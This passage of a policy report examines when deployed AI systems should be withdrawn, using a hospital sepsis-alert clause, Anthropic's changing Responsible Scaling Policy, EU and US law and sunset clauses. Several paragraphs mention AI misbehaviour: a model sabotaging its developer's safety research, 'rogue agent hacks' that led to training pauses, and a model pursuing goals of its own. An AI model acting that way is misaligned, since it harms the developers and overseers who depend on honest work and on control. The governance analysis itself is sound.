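The two thresholds follow *High Time for Pathology AI*, which separates warnings from stops and recommends investigating the cause before retraining. The $30,000 is the cost of the charts and the switchover in the earlier example. *Statement 40* requires Australian agencies to identify the alternatives needed to keep a service going. An alternative that exists only in a plan may not work on a busy night, so the clause has nurses practice with the charts. The default and the decider are probably the parts most likely to matter. Sunset clauses and military base closures test the default, and drug approvals and bank closures test the decider.

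### How often a sound model fails the check

Even with these terms fixed, chance affects every check. Suppose the model's true precision is 25%, so it should stay. Measured precision in a sample of n patients varies around the true value p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 400 patients, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/400), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 20% floor is 5 points, or 2.3 standard errors, below the true value. Under the normal approximation, a result that low occurs about 1% of the time.

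The risk grows with repetition. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in twelve is 1 − (1 − 0.0105)¹², or about 12%. A smaller sample makes this much worse:

| | 100 patients per check | 400 patients per check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model (25%) fails a given check | 12% | 1% |
| Sound model fails at least one of twelve checks | 80% | 12% |
| Failing model (15%) fails a given check | 92% | More than 99% |

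With 100 patients, a hospital that checks monthly would probably have to switch off a good model within a year. With 400 patients, it would usually keep the good model and would almost certainly catch a fall to 15% at the next check.

These figures depend on counting patients rather than alerts. If each patient triggers four alerts and all four are right or wrong together, 400 alerts contain only as much information as 100 patients. The clause would then appear to have a 1% error rate when the actual rate was 12%.

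The distance between the floor and the expected precision also matters. A model with a true precision of 22%, above the 20% floor, would still fail a 400-patient check about 17% of the time and at least one of twelve such checks about 89% of the time. A hospital that expects 22% should therefore set a lower floor or use a larger sample. A model that has slipped to 19% would pass a given check about 30% of the time. No sample a hospital can realistically collect will distinguish 19% from 20% with confidence, so the floor should be set at a level where small errors in either direction don't matter much.

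Some tools raise alerts too slowly to provide a large sample. The stricter setting in Yan and colleagues' example raised about seven alerts a month, so collecting 400 would take almost five years. A hospital could instead use 100 patients per check and require two failed checks in a row. That would cut the chance of a false withdrawal over twelve checks from 80% to about 14%. The response would be slower, with about an 85% chance of catching a model at 15% in the first two checks. At seven alerts a month, even those two checks would take more than two years, so a fixed expiry date would probably work better.

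### Why noisy triggers teach people to override

False triggers do lasting damage because people who override a trigger are usually right. Suppose there is a 5% chance at each check that precision has fallen to 15%, and otherwise it is 25%. With 100 patients per check, about 72% of triggers would be false. A committee that ignored every trigger would be right that often, and its members would reasonably conclude that a trigger means little. With 400 patients per check, only about 17% of triggers would be false.

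False triggers also affect the override model, because publishing an override is embarrassing only if readers think the override was wrong. After a few false triggers, they may see overriding as common sense. If S drops from 30 to 9, then even with q at 0.9 the loss from overriding is only 9.1, which is less than the loss of 10 from withdrawing, so the system stays deployed. The effort A probably falls as well, since the committee can copy its reasons from last time.

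Clinicians already react this way to the alerts themselves. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston about the pop-up warnings in its records system. Clinicians described losing trust after too many false warnings and then overriding most warnings, whether or not a particular one was useful. Earlier research they cite found staff ignored up to 96% of alerts. A committee sees far fewer triggers than a doctor sees pop-ups, so it might learn more slowly, but from the same kind of evidence.

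A withdrawal criterion should specify acceptable error rates along with the threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends defining tolerances for both false positives and false negatives. If a clause states only "below 20%", the error rates depend on whatever sample is available.

### What monitoring can deliver

The draft clause's weakest assumption may be that a hospital can find out, for each of 400 patients, whether the alert was right. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), drew on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants asked how to set performance baselines and said they needed thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. They also described a shortage of reliable data on the right answers. Such data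 often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive.

Several of their other complaints bear on withdrawal. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others found it hard to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. At the hospital, such releases could mean that two versions of the model had scored the 400 patients in one check. Participants also asked how far anyone could trust an organization's monitoring of its own compliance. The workshops gathered opinions without measuring how common these problems are, and the report is mostly about generative AI. Still, a sepsis alert is among the easier systems to monitor because each alert eventually proves right or wrong, whereas if a chatbot drafted letters to patients, people would have to judge every sampled letter.

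Monitoring also depends on someone being responsible for it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, informatics specialists and legal experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, and found no well-established monitoring system at any of the interviewees' institutions. Researchers thought that hospital IT departments might do the monitoring, but said those departments were too busy. One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed.

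Owens and colleagues suggest that some of this ignorance is convenient, because institutions can sometimes avoid liability for harms they did not know about. In the override model, a hospital that never measures precision has reduced q almost to zero without overriding anything. The draft clause tries to prevent this by counting a missing check as a failed one, since otherwise the easiest way to escape the clause would be to stop measuring.

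Meanwhile, poor performance can continue for a long time. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* studied an alert in two county emergency departments. The alert missed too many sepsis cases to be useful, and it avoided flagging patients without sepsis only about as well as a random alert would have. It was live throughout the study period.

Finally, models can interfere with each other. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated models that predicted death or kidney injury, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions. As ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) explains, a model that changes how doctors treat patients can impair other models as well as itself. The sepsis alert could therefore fail its check because the hospital had installed a good kidney model. The University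 of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* stresses the need to track which patients the predictions have affected. The hospital could use such a record to find out why precision fell. The draft clause would still require withdrawal, because nurses would receive the same false alarms whatever the cause.

### What hospitals have done

It is hard to find a hospital that has published both a numerical retirement threshold for an AI model and a record of what happened when the model crossed it. The closest case is the pop-up alerts at Brigham and Women's, most of which are not AI. Each month, the information systems team reviews alerts that clinicians rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less, and takes some back to the committees that approved them. As a result, according to Khan and Schnipper, the hospital discontinues zero to two alerts a month out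 of thousands.

The threshold is low. A member of the information systems team called an alert that clinicians accept 20% of the time "a really good" one. Yet the committees are often reluctant to change or retire an alert, usually because they recommended it themselves. Staff also said they lacked time for more thorough reviews.

Both sides of the argument can use this example. Even an almost useless alert tends to survive, which fits the view that institutions keep running what they have started. However, supporters of well-written criteria would expect the Brigham rule to fail, because it has only some of the parts in the draft clause. It has a number and a schedule, but crossing the number only starts a discussion, the alert stays on by default, and the original sponsors have a say in whether it is retired. It is also unclear from the interviews how many alerts fall below 1%, so the share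 that the hospital retires could be tiny or fairly large.

When a predictive model crosses a threshold, the usual response may be to repair it. An informatics specialist interviewed by Owens and colleagues said that predictions "always" drift, and that when they move outside the set limits, the team tries retraining the model and changing the thresholds, or building a better model. That is often sensible, since drift doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate. But if the same people can retrain the model and move the threshold, they never have to switch it off, whatever the results.

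The University of Wisconsin's health system, whose two retired models were ones it no longer needed, has a more structured process. Liao and colleagues describe subcommittees that keep meeting on a fixed schedule after deployment, and principles that call for re-evaluation criteria. As evidence that the monitoring works, they cite cases in which the hospital replaced a model with a better-performing version. This suggests that the hospital is more likely to upgrade a weak model than to withdraw it. That may be good for patients, but it doesn't test the harder case, in which a model fails and no better version is ready.

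Hospitals are technically able to switch models off quickly if they want to. During the first wave of COVID-19, changes in patients and in care altered the pattern of sepsis alerts, and one hospital temporarily disabled them, according to ACP Internist. But a pandemic gives everyone the same reason to act at the same time, whereas during a slow fall from 25% to 15%, switching off may never seem urgent. A written threshold is supposed to fix a point at which to act.

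### Whoever can write the clause can rewrite it

Suppose the hospital adopts the draft clause and the AI system fails a check. The committee can meet that afternoon and change the floor to 15% instead of overriding the clause. If nobody outside the room hears about it, the amendment's only burden is two hours of meeting time, far less than the 28 assigned to an override in the model. A criterion is only as strong as the easiest way around it, and when an institution writes its own rule, the easiest way is often to change the rule.

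Elster came to a similar conclusion about constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that the people who write them often want to bind others and not themselves, and that a society, unlike a person, usually has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. On that account, a committee "binds itself" mostly in a metaphorical sense.

Supporters of this view reply that rewriting a criterion can be made slow, public and difficult. Under the draft clause, an amendment takes 90 days, while the alerts are switched off after 14, or after 44 with the one permitted extension. The committee could still lower the floor and bring the model back, but not in time to stop the withdrawal. For at least a year, staff would also see that the model had failed under the old floor and passed under the new one.

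This works only if the committee can't abolish the 90-day notice period by a simple vote. Someone else therefore has to hold part of the power to amend it, as the third party did in Schelling's bet. A hospital has more candidates for this role than a whole society does. It could write the clause into its contract with the vendor, or give its insurer a right to object, so that neither side could change the terms alone. The vendor is the weaker choice because it would usually be happy to agree to a lower floor.

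AI developers are in a harder position, since they wrote their own if-then commitments and had good reasons to keep them open to change. As the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, most of the early frameworks were explicitly preliminary, and OpenAI labeled its own "Beta". Developers are still learning how to test for dangerous capabilities, so they should expect to revise their thresholds. But an outsider can't tell whether a company revised a threshold because it learned something or because its newest model was about to cross it, unless the company also publishes that model's results under the old threshold.

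## The view that a criterion should yield when circumstances change

The draft clause for the sepsis alert allows one 30-day extension and no other exceptions. If the model fails its check at the start of a three-month flu epidemic, when half the nurses who know the manual charts are off sick, withdrawing it could harm more patients than keeping it. Nobody can list every such case beforehand, so supporters of a third view want criteria that can yield when circumstances change. But a committee that wants to keep its model can nearly always point to something that has changed.

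### A rule with an expensive exit

Economists met the same difficulty in monetary policy, and Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) proposes an answer. The paper starts from a problem of time inconsistency: a government can briefly raise employment by letting inflation run higher than people expect, but people come to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Kenneth Rogoff had suggested in 1985 that the government delegate the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers inflation, but such a banker does too little when a severe shock hits employment.

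In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the central banker but incurs a penalty fixed in advance. After a small shock, the penalty would outweigh the government's gain from overruling, so the banker sets policy alone. After a severe shock, the government would accept the penalty to avoid the banker's preferred policy. The banker foresees this and gives way just enough to make overruling not worthwhile, so the government never uses its power. The best penalty is above zero, because the banker would otherwise have no independence, but low enough to allow a proper response to a disaster.

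The same reasoning applies to the alert model, again with invented figures. Suppose the trigger fires ten times, and each time the committee gains 20 by overriding it, because it avoids disruption and embarrassment. In each of the nine ordinary cases, keeping the model harms patients by 10. In the tenth, during the epidemic, keeping it prevents 60 of harm to them. A committee that weighs patients and itself equally sees a gain of 10 from overriding in an ordinary case and 80 in the epidemic.

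| Cost of an override to the committee | Nine ordinary cases | The epidemic | Effect on patients, compared with always withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the model | Keeps the model | 30 worse |
| 15 | Withdraws | Keeps the model | 60 better |
| 100 | Withdraws | Withdraws | No difference |

Any override penalty between 10 and 80 would work as well as 15, so the hospital doesn't have to set it exactly. But the penalty, which is qS + A in the earlier override model, has to rise with what the committee stands to gain. If that gain rose from 20 to 100, the penalty would have to be between 90 and 160, and a penalty of 15 would not stop any overrides.

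Rosendorff and Milner made a similar argument about trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Many agreements let a government restore a tariff when imports surge. This exit can help an agreement last, but only if using it carries a penalty, since otherwise governments would use it all the time.

### A withdrawal that a regulator reversed

The handling of natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, is one example of a defensible change of mind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004 based on one year of trial results. In February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. Investigators then found a third case, in a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease.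 Two of the three patients died.

Yousry and colleagues (2006) then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials and found no further cases of PML. They estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment. A two-year trial had found that disability worsened for 17% of patients on natalizumab and 29% on a placebo. At those rates, if 1,000 patients took the drug for two years, about 120 fewer would get worse and one or two would develop PML. This comparison somewhat overstates the drug's benefit, because many patients would otherwise have taken another treatment instead of nothing.

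In March 2006 a panel of outside experts unanimously recommended returning natalizumab to the market, and the FDA agreed that June. It allowed the drug to be used only on its own, mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed, and only through registered doctors and infusion centers that checked patients regularly.

The risk was higher than first estimated. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) counted 212 cases of PML among about 99,600 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. But by then doctors could tell which patients were most at risk. The rate was below 0.1 per 1,000 in patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML, and about 11 per 1,000 in those with three known risk factors.

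The reversal is defensible mostly because of how it happened. The drug stayed off the market for about 15 months while people gathered evidence that nobody had when sales stopped. The companies didn't decide on its return, and it came back for a narrower group. The delay was hard on patients who had been doing well on the drug. The case also doesn't involve a precommitted criterion, because nobody had set in advance the number of infections that would end sales. Still, a hospital could follow the same order with an AI model, withdrawing it first and leaving those who want it back to argue for its return.

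### How Anthropic's pause commitment disappeared

Among AI developers, the best-documented case of a criterion giving way is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind.

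That version had a narrow exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. The example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Such an emergency is close to Lohmann's severe shock.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest in making the case to the US government for regulation. Rivals with weaker safeguards are common in a competitive industry, so the exception no longer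 depended on a rare event. The opening of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Some smaller requirements also changed. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from a review of the policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Some tests were not designed to provide a safety buffer that the policy called for, and the next version dropped the specific figure for the buffer. Anthropic judged the safety effects to be minimal, and the three-day delay was probably harmless. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to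 stop. It said this was because the relevant dangers didn't depend much on such people stealing a model.

Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment on February 24, 2026. Holden Karnofsky, whose explanation of if-then commitments appeared in the previous section, led the rewrite. Anthropic remained committed to its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by state hackers, became recommendations for the whole industry. The new version also introduced Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of public but nonbinding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company met at least one of those goals early, finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026 against a target of January 2027.

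The version now in force is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July 8. It still commits the company to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their protections. In any other case the company "would strongly consider pausing" but does not commit to doing so.

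Neither situation looks likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to get in a race that close. The other condition covers all competitors, so one careless company is enough to make it fail.

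### Whether the reasons hold up

Anthropic's first reason is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is convincing for some dangers, since a would-be attacker whom Claude refuses to help can try another model. It is less convincing for a danger that comes from a particular company's system, such as a model that sabotages its developer's safety research, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make that sabotage any less likely.

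Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The company could have kept the version 2 exit and used it when a reckless competitor appeared. Williams and Freund considered this option but disliked it, because Anthropic would then have an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. But that incentive still exists under version 3.4, since Anthropic can justify going ahead by comparing itself with others. Version 3.4 adds a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, approve the report if that comparison plays a major role. Mowshowitz objects that the old exit at least assumed somebody else had gone first, whereas Anthropic may now cross a threshold before anyone else does.

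The second reason is that a company pausing alone would fall behind. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but events in 2026 suggest it applies mainly to long pauses. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that it was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's share price can't show whether rivals gained ground, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

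No rule required either pause. A month before the second one, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the company's share prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. A supporter of flexibility can fairly point out that discretion produced caution here. But outsiders could not have predicted that caution, and Anthropic alone will decide whether to extend the delay in January. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". He didn't define "extended", so his criterion may be hard to apply.

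Anthropic's remaining reason is that a threshold with burdensome consequences discourages a company from admitting that it has reached it. Some evidence for this comes from just before the rewrite. One threshold in version 2 was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but called ruling it out "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished that threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one, under which AI would roughly double the pace of AI progress. By the definitions used earlier, this comes close to defining a trigger away. In Anthropic's favor, it had already published a report on sabotage risk from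 Opus 4.6, despite saying the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic has also changed the higher threshold. The July revision specified that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross it, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to put into words.

If softer consequences make honesty easier, Anthropic should have declared this threshold met more readily, and it did so on November 10. In a prospectus amendment quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement from Anthropic. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things, so the declaration supports the argument only modestly.

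The declaration may also have come late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, where 2 would count as crossing. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the view that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

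METR's involvement also suggests a different remedy. Anthropic kept the declaration for itself and softened its consequences. It could instead have left the consequences unchanged and let someone else make the declaration, as the draft hospital clause does with its director of quality. Lack of access would not prevent this, since METR saw extensive private data. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, although they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. That weakens Risk Reports as a replacement for the pause commitment, because outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

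### Whether it was a broken promise

The critics' complaint is mainly about what people believed before the change. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to a skeptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. Some people chose to work for Anthropic or support it partly because they believed this.

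Yet Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Williams and Freund think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments nobody will follow, and say they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The two sides therefore agree that the 2023 commitment would probably not have held under pressure.

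On Lohmann's account, the reputational damage is useful because it penalizes using the exit. Without that penalty, the next commitment would mean even less. But Anthropic replaced the rule on its own authority before the circumstances that would have justified an exception had arisen, so it did not really use an exit. The makers of natalizumab could not have done the equivalent, because the FDA decided when the drug returned to the market. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might now weaken them without adding anything in return.

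### Models already in use

All of this concerns withdrawal only indirectly, because frontier developers' safety policies mainly govern the training and release of new models and contain little about when a developer must withdraw a model that customers already use.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy contained a withdrawal criterion. If the company found that a deployed model needed ASL-3 safeguards, and it could supply neither those nor adequate interim ones, it would replace the model with a less capable one until it could supply them. Anthropic made the finding itself, but the clause specified what it then had to do. Version 3.4 has no such clause. It requires Risk Reports to explain why the benefits of the company's models justify their risks, and it leaves decisions about deployment to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The removal of the pause commitment received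 more press coverage, but the removal of this clause arguably matters more for withdrawal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) provides for reviewing the safety case for a model after release and updating its safeguards. Neither company sets a specific level of risk or number of incidents at which it must switch off a deployed model. OpenAI has retired models, including GPT-4o,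 but as product decisions.

Recent criticism of Anthropic has likewise centered on future models. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them argue it has pushed the industry closer to using AI models to build more capable successors. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on this practice. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety concerns, spoke at the protest. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei wrote on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause applies to new models and does not specify what would make the company remove an existing one.

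The competitive argument is also weaker for withdrawal than for training. A company that stops training falls behind in research every week, while one that withdraws a model keeps its researchers, its computers and the model itself, and can usually offer customers the previous version. It loses revenue and some customers for good, but it can continue the safety research that Anthropic fears losing.

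### A rule that covers every developer

If a criterion must yield because of competition, a rule that binds all the competitors should remove the need to yield. Suppose three companies sell models that could help an attacker, and the expected harm is 10. If one company withdraws its model, most attackers switch to the others, and the harm falls only to 9. Each company would lose 2 by withdrawing, so none will do it alone, even if it cares about the harm as much as its own losses. If all three withdraw, they prevent harm of 10 and lose a total of 6.

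The companies say they want something like this. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a slowdown but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. OpenAI argued in a report, quoted in Al Jazeera's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause, warns humans risk losing control*, that democratic governments should set the rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the government enough power to stop, or at least discourage, companies from deploying models that could well cause a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI if necessary. By Williams and Freund's reasoning, Anthropic's own logic obliges it to push for strong regulation. Amodei's November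 essay partly answers that criticism by proposing testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits for the whole industry.

A pause in training would be hard to enforce. Anthropic has pointed out that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026), and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. It is much easier to check whether a public model has been withdrawn, because any customer can see whether it is still available. A rule governing sales in a market also covers foreign companies that sell there, but it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, or copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

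Existing laws go part of the way, and the European Union's go furthest:

| Rule | What it requires on withdrawal | Who decides | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it | The provider | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | An authority can order the operator of a risky system that breaks the rules to fix, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most | National authorities | August 2026 |
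| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risk is unacceptable | The developer | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No withdrawal duty; large developers must follow their own published frameworks | The developer, with fines sought by the attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No withdrawal duty; similar to SB 53 | The developer, with state oversight | January 2027 |

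Article 20 is close to a non-compliance criterion, but the provider can always choose to repair the system instead of withdrawing it. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The postponement was an extension of the kind this report counts. It did not change Article 79's date, but authorities have fewer breaches to act on until the high-risk requirements apply. The wording of an order will also matter, because in the Act "withdrawal" means stopping a system from reaching further buyers, while "recall" includes disabling systems already in use. An order that only withdrew a sepsis alert would leave it running in every hospital that had bought it.

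General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT come under separate provisions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request under Article 93 that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice helps developers show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Anthropic's European commitments therefore still include a version of the withdrawal clause missing from its own policy. But the developer still defines acceptable risk, the part of the criterion that a company under pressure would most want to control.

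Under SB 53, a company can break the law by ignoring a framework that was once voluntary. But a developer may change its framework, which Lohmann would call an exit, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty for ignoring the framework is up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company like Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May 2026. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's negotiated amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

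Enforcement has barely begun, and no regulator appears to have used any of the provisions in the table to remove a general-purpose model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had another capability. Even if the watchdog was right, the law's remedy is a fine, and the model could stay on sale.

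Older law has led to a withdrawal, at least briefly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority set conditions for ChatGPT's return that nobody had written into a policy beforehand. OpenAI met the main ones, including adding privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks after blocking it.

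## What sunset clauses and military base closures show about expiry by default

Most of the legal rules in the previous section stop an AI system only if somebody acts. A sunset clause reverses this default, so that doing nothing ends the system. If inertia is the main reason bad systems survive, this change should make a large difference. Legislatures have been trying sunset clauses for fifty years.

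### Expiry compared with a duty to review

Most sunset clauses combine an expiry date with an evaluation before that date. *Mut zum Gesetz auf Zeit* (Hoffmann and Kullas, 2026), a study for a German foundation that represents family businesses, calls this a "hard" sunset. A "soft" sunset also requires an evaluation, but the rule stays in force regardless of what the evaluation finds or whether anyone carries it out. Supporters of a rule therefore need a majority to renew it under a hard sunset, while critics need one to repeal it under a soft sunset.

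Suppose changing the law requires three bodies to agree, such as two chambers and a president, and each independently wants to keep a certain law with probability p. With a sunset clause, the law survives only if all three want to keep it, so it survives with probability p³. Without one, it survives unless all three want it gone, so it survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

| Chance that each body wants to keep the law | Law survives with a sunset clause | Law survives without one | Difference |
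|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 75 points |
| 80% | 51% | 99% | 48 points |
| 95% | 86% | More than 99.9% | 14 points |

Parties link real chambers and presidents, so their decisions are not independent and the true differences are probably smaller. But the default should still matter a lot when opinion is divided and much less when nearly everyone wants to keep the law.

With only one body, both formulas reduce to p, so the default makes no difference. The hospital committee is roughly in this position. If it always votes on whether to keep its alert model, an expiry date won't change the result. The date helps only if the committee would otherwise not vote, which may be common, given how rarely anyone re-evaluates clinical AI tools after deployment.

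Virginia has a soft sunset, which requires agencies to review their regulations every four years. According to Hoffmann and Kullas, agencies often skipped the review or used a checklist to confirm that everything was still necessary. In 2022 the governor set up an office to enforce the reviews, with a target of cutting requirements by 25%. In his final report, he said agencies had removed or eased 35.7% of them. If that self-reported figure is right, a duty to review can produce results when someone powerful wants them.

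South Korea also relies mainly on reviews. Its regulatory reform committee reports that they led to the abolition or easing of about 20% of the rules examined. Critics complain that many reviews are superficial, which may be partly due to the workload. *Bürokratieabbau durch Sunset-Legislation* (Freytag and Schuhmann, 2022) cites an OECD finding that some Korean authorities had to review an average of one regulation a day.

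Australia uses hard sunsets for regulations and similar instruments, which lapse after ten years. Hoffmann and Kullas report that, according to a 2017 review, 20% of the instruments on the expiry lists had lapsed, agencies had repealed another 17% without replacing them, and they had replaced 23%. So 37% disappeared without a successor. That looks better than the Korean figure, but some of the Australian instruments were probably no longer in use, and letting those lapse took no resolve.

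Australia has also exempted some of its most important rules from expiry, including its main migration and company regulations. The government argued that people needed to plan for the long term and that expiry would create economic uncertainty. Exempting rules because so many people rely on them is a kind of reclassification, and it makes the record of the remaining rules look better.

Idaho's legislature has to pass a bill every year to keep the state's administrative rules in force. In 2019 a dispute stopped it from doing so for the first time, and the whole code expired. The governor had agencies reissue most of the rules temporarily, so the state was not left without regulations, but he also made agencies justify the rules they kept. The code has since shrunk by 38%, from 8,553 pages to 5,318, though Hoffmann and Kullas point out that page counts don't measure how much work the rules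 cause. The lapse moved the decision from a legislature that couldn't agree to a governor who wanted fewer rules, and this may have mattered more than the expiry itself.

### Texas and the state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. In a survey published in *Public Administration Review* in 1990, Richard Kearney counted 36 states that had adopted such laws by 1981, and found that a third of them had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of staff time and attracted heavy lobbying, but ended few agencies.

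Texas kept its law and has the best-known record. Each agency is automatically abolished on a set date unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it. That date usually comes up every 12 years. Beforehand, the Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators, reviews the agency and recommends whether to keep it and what to change. If the bill fails or never gets a vote, the agency normally has a year to wind up its business.

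The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives these totals since 1977:

| | Number | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of agencies and programs | 603 | 100% |
| Abolished | 42 | 7% |
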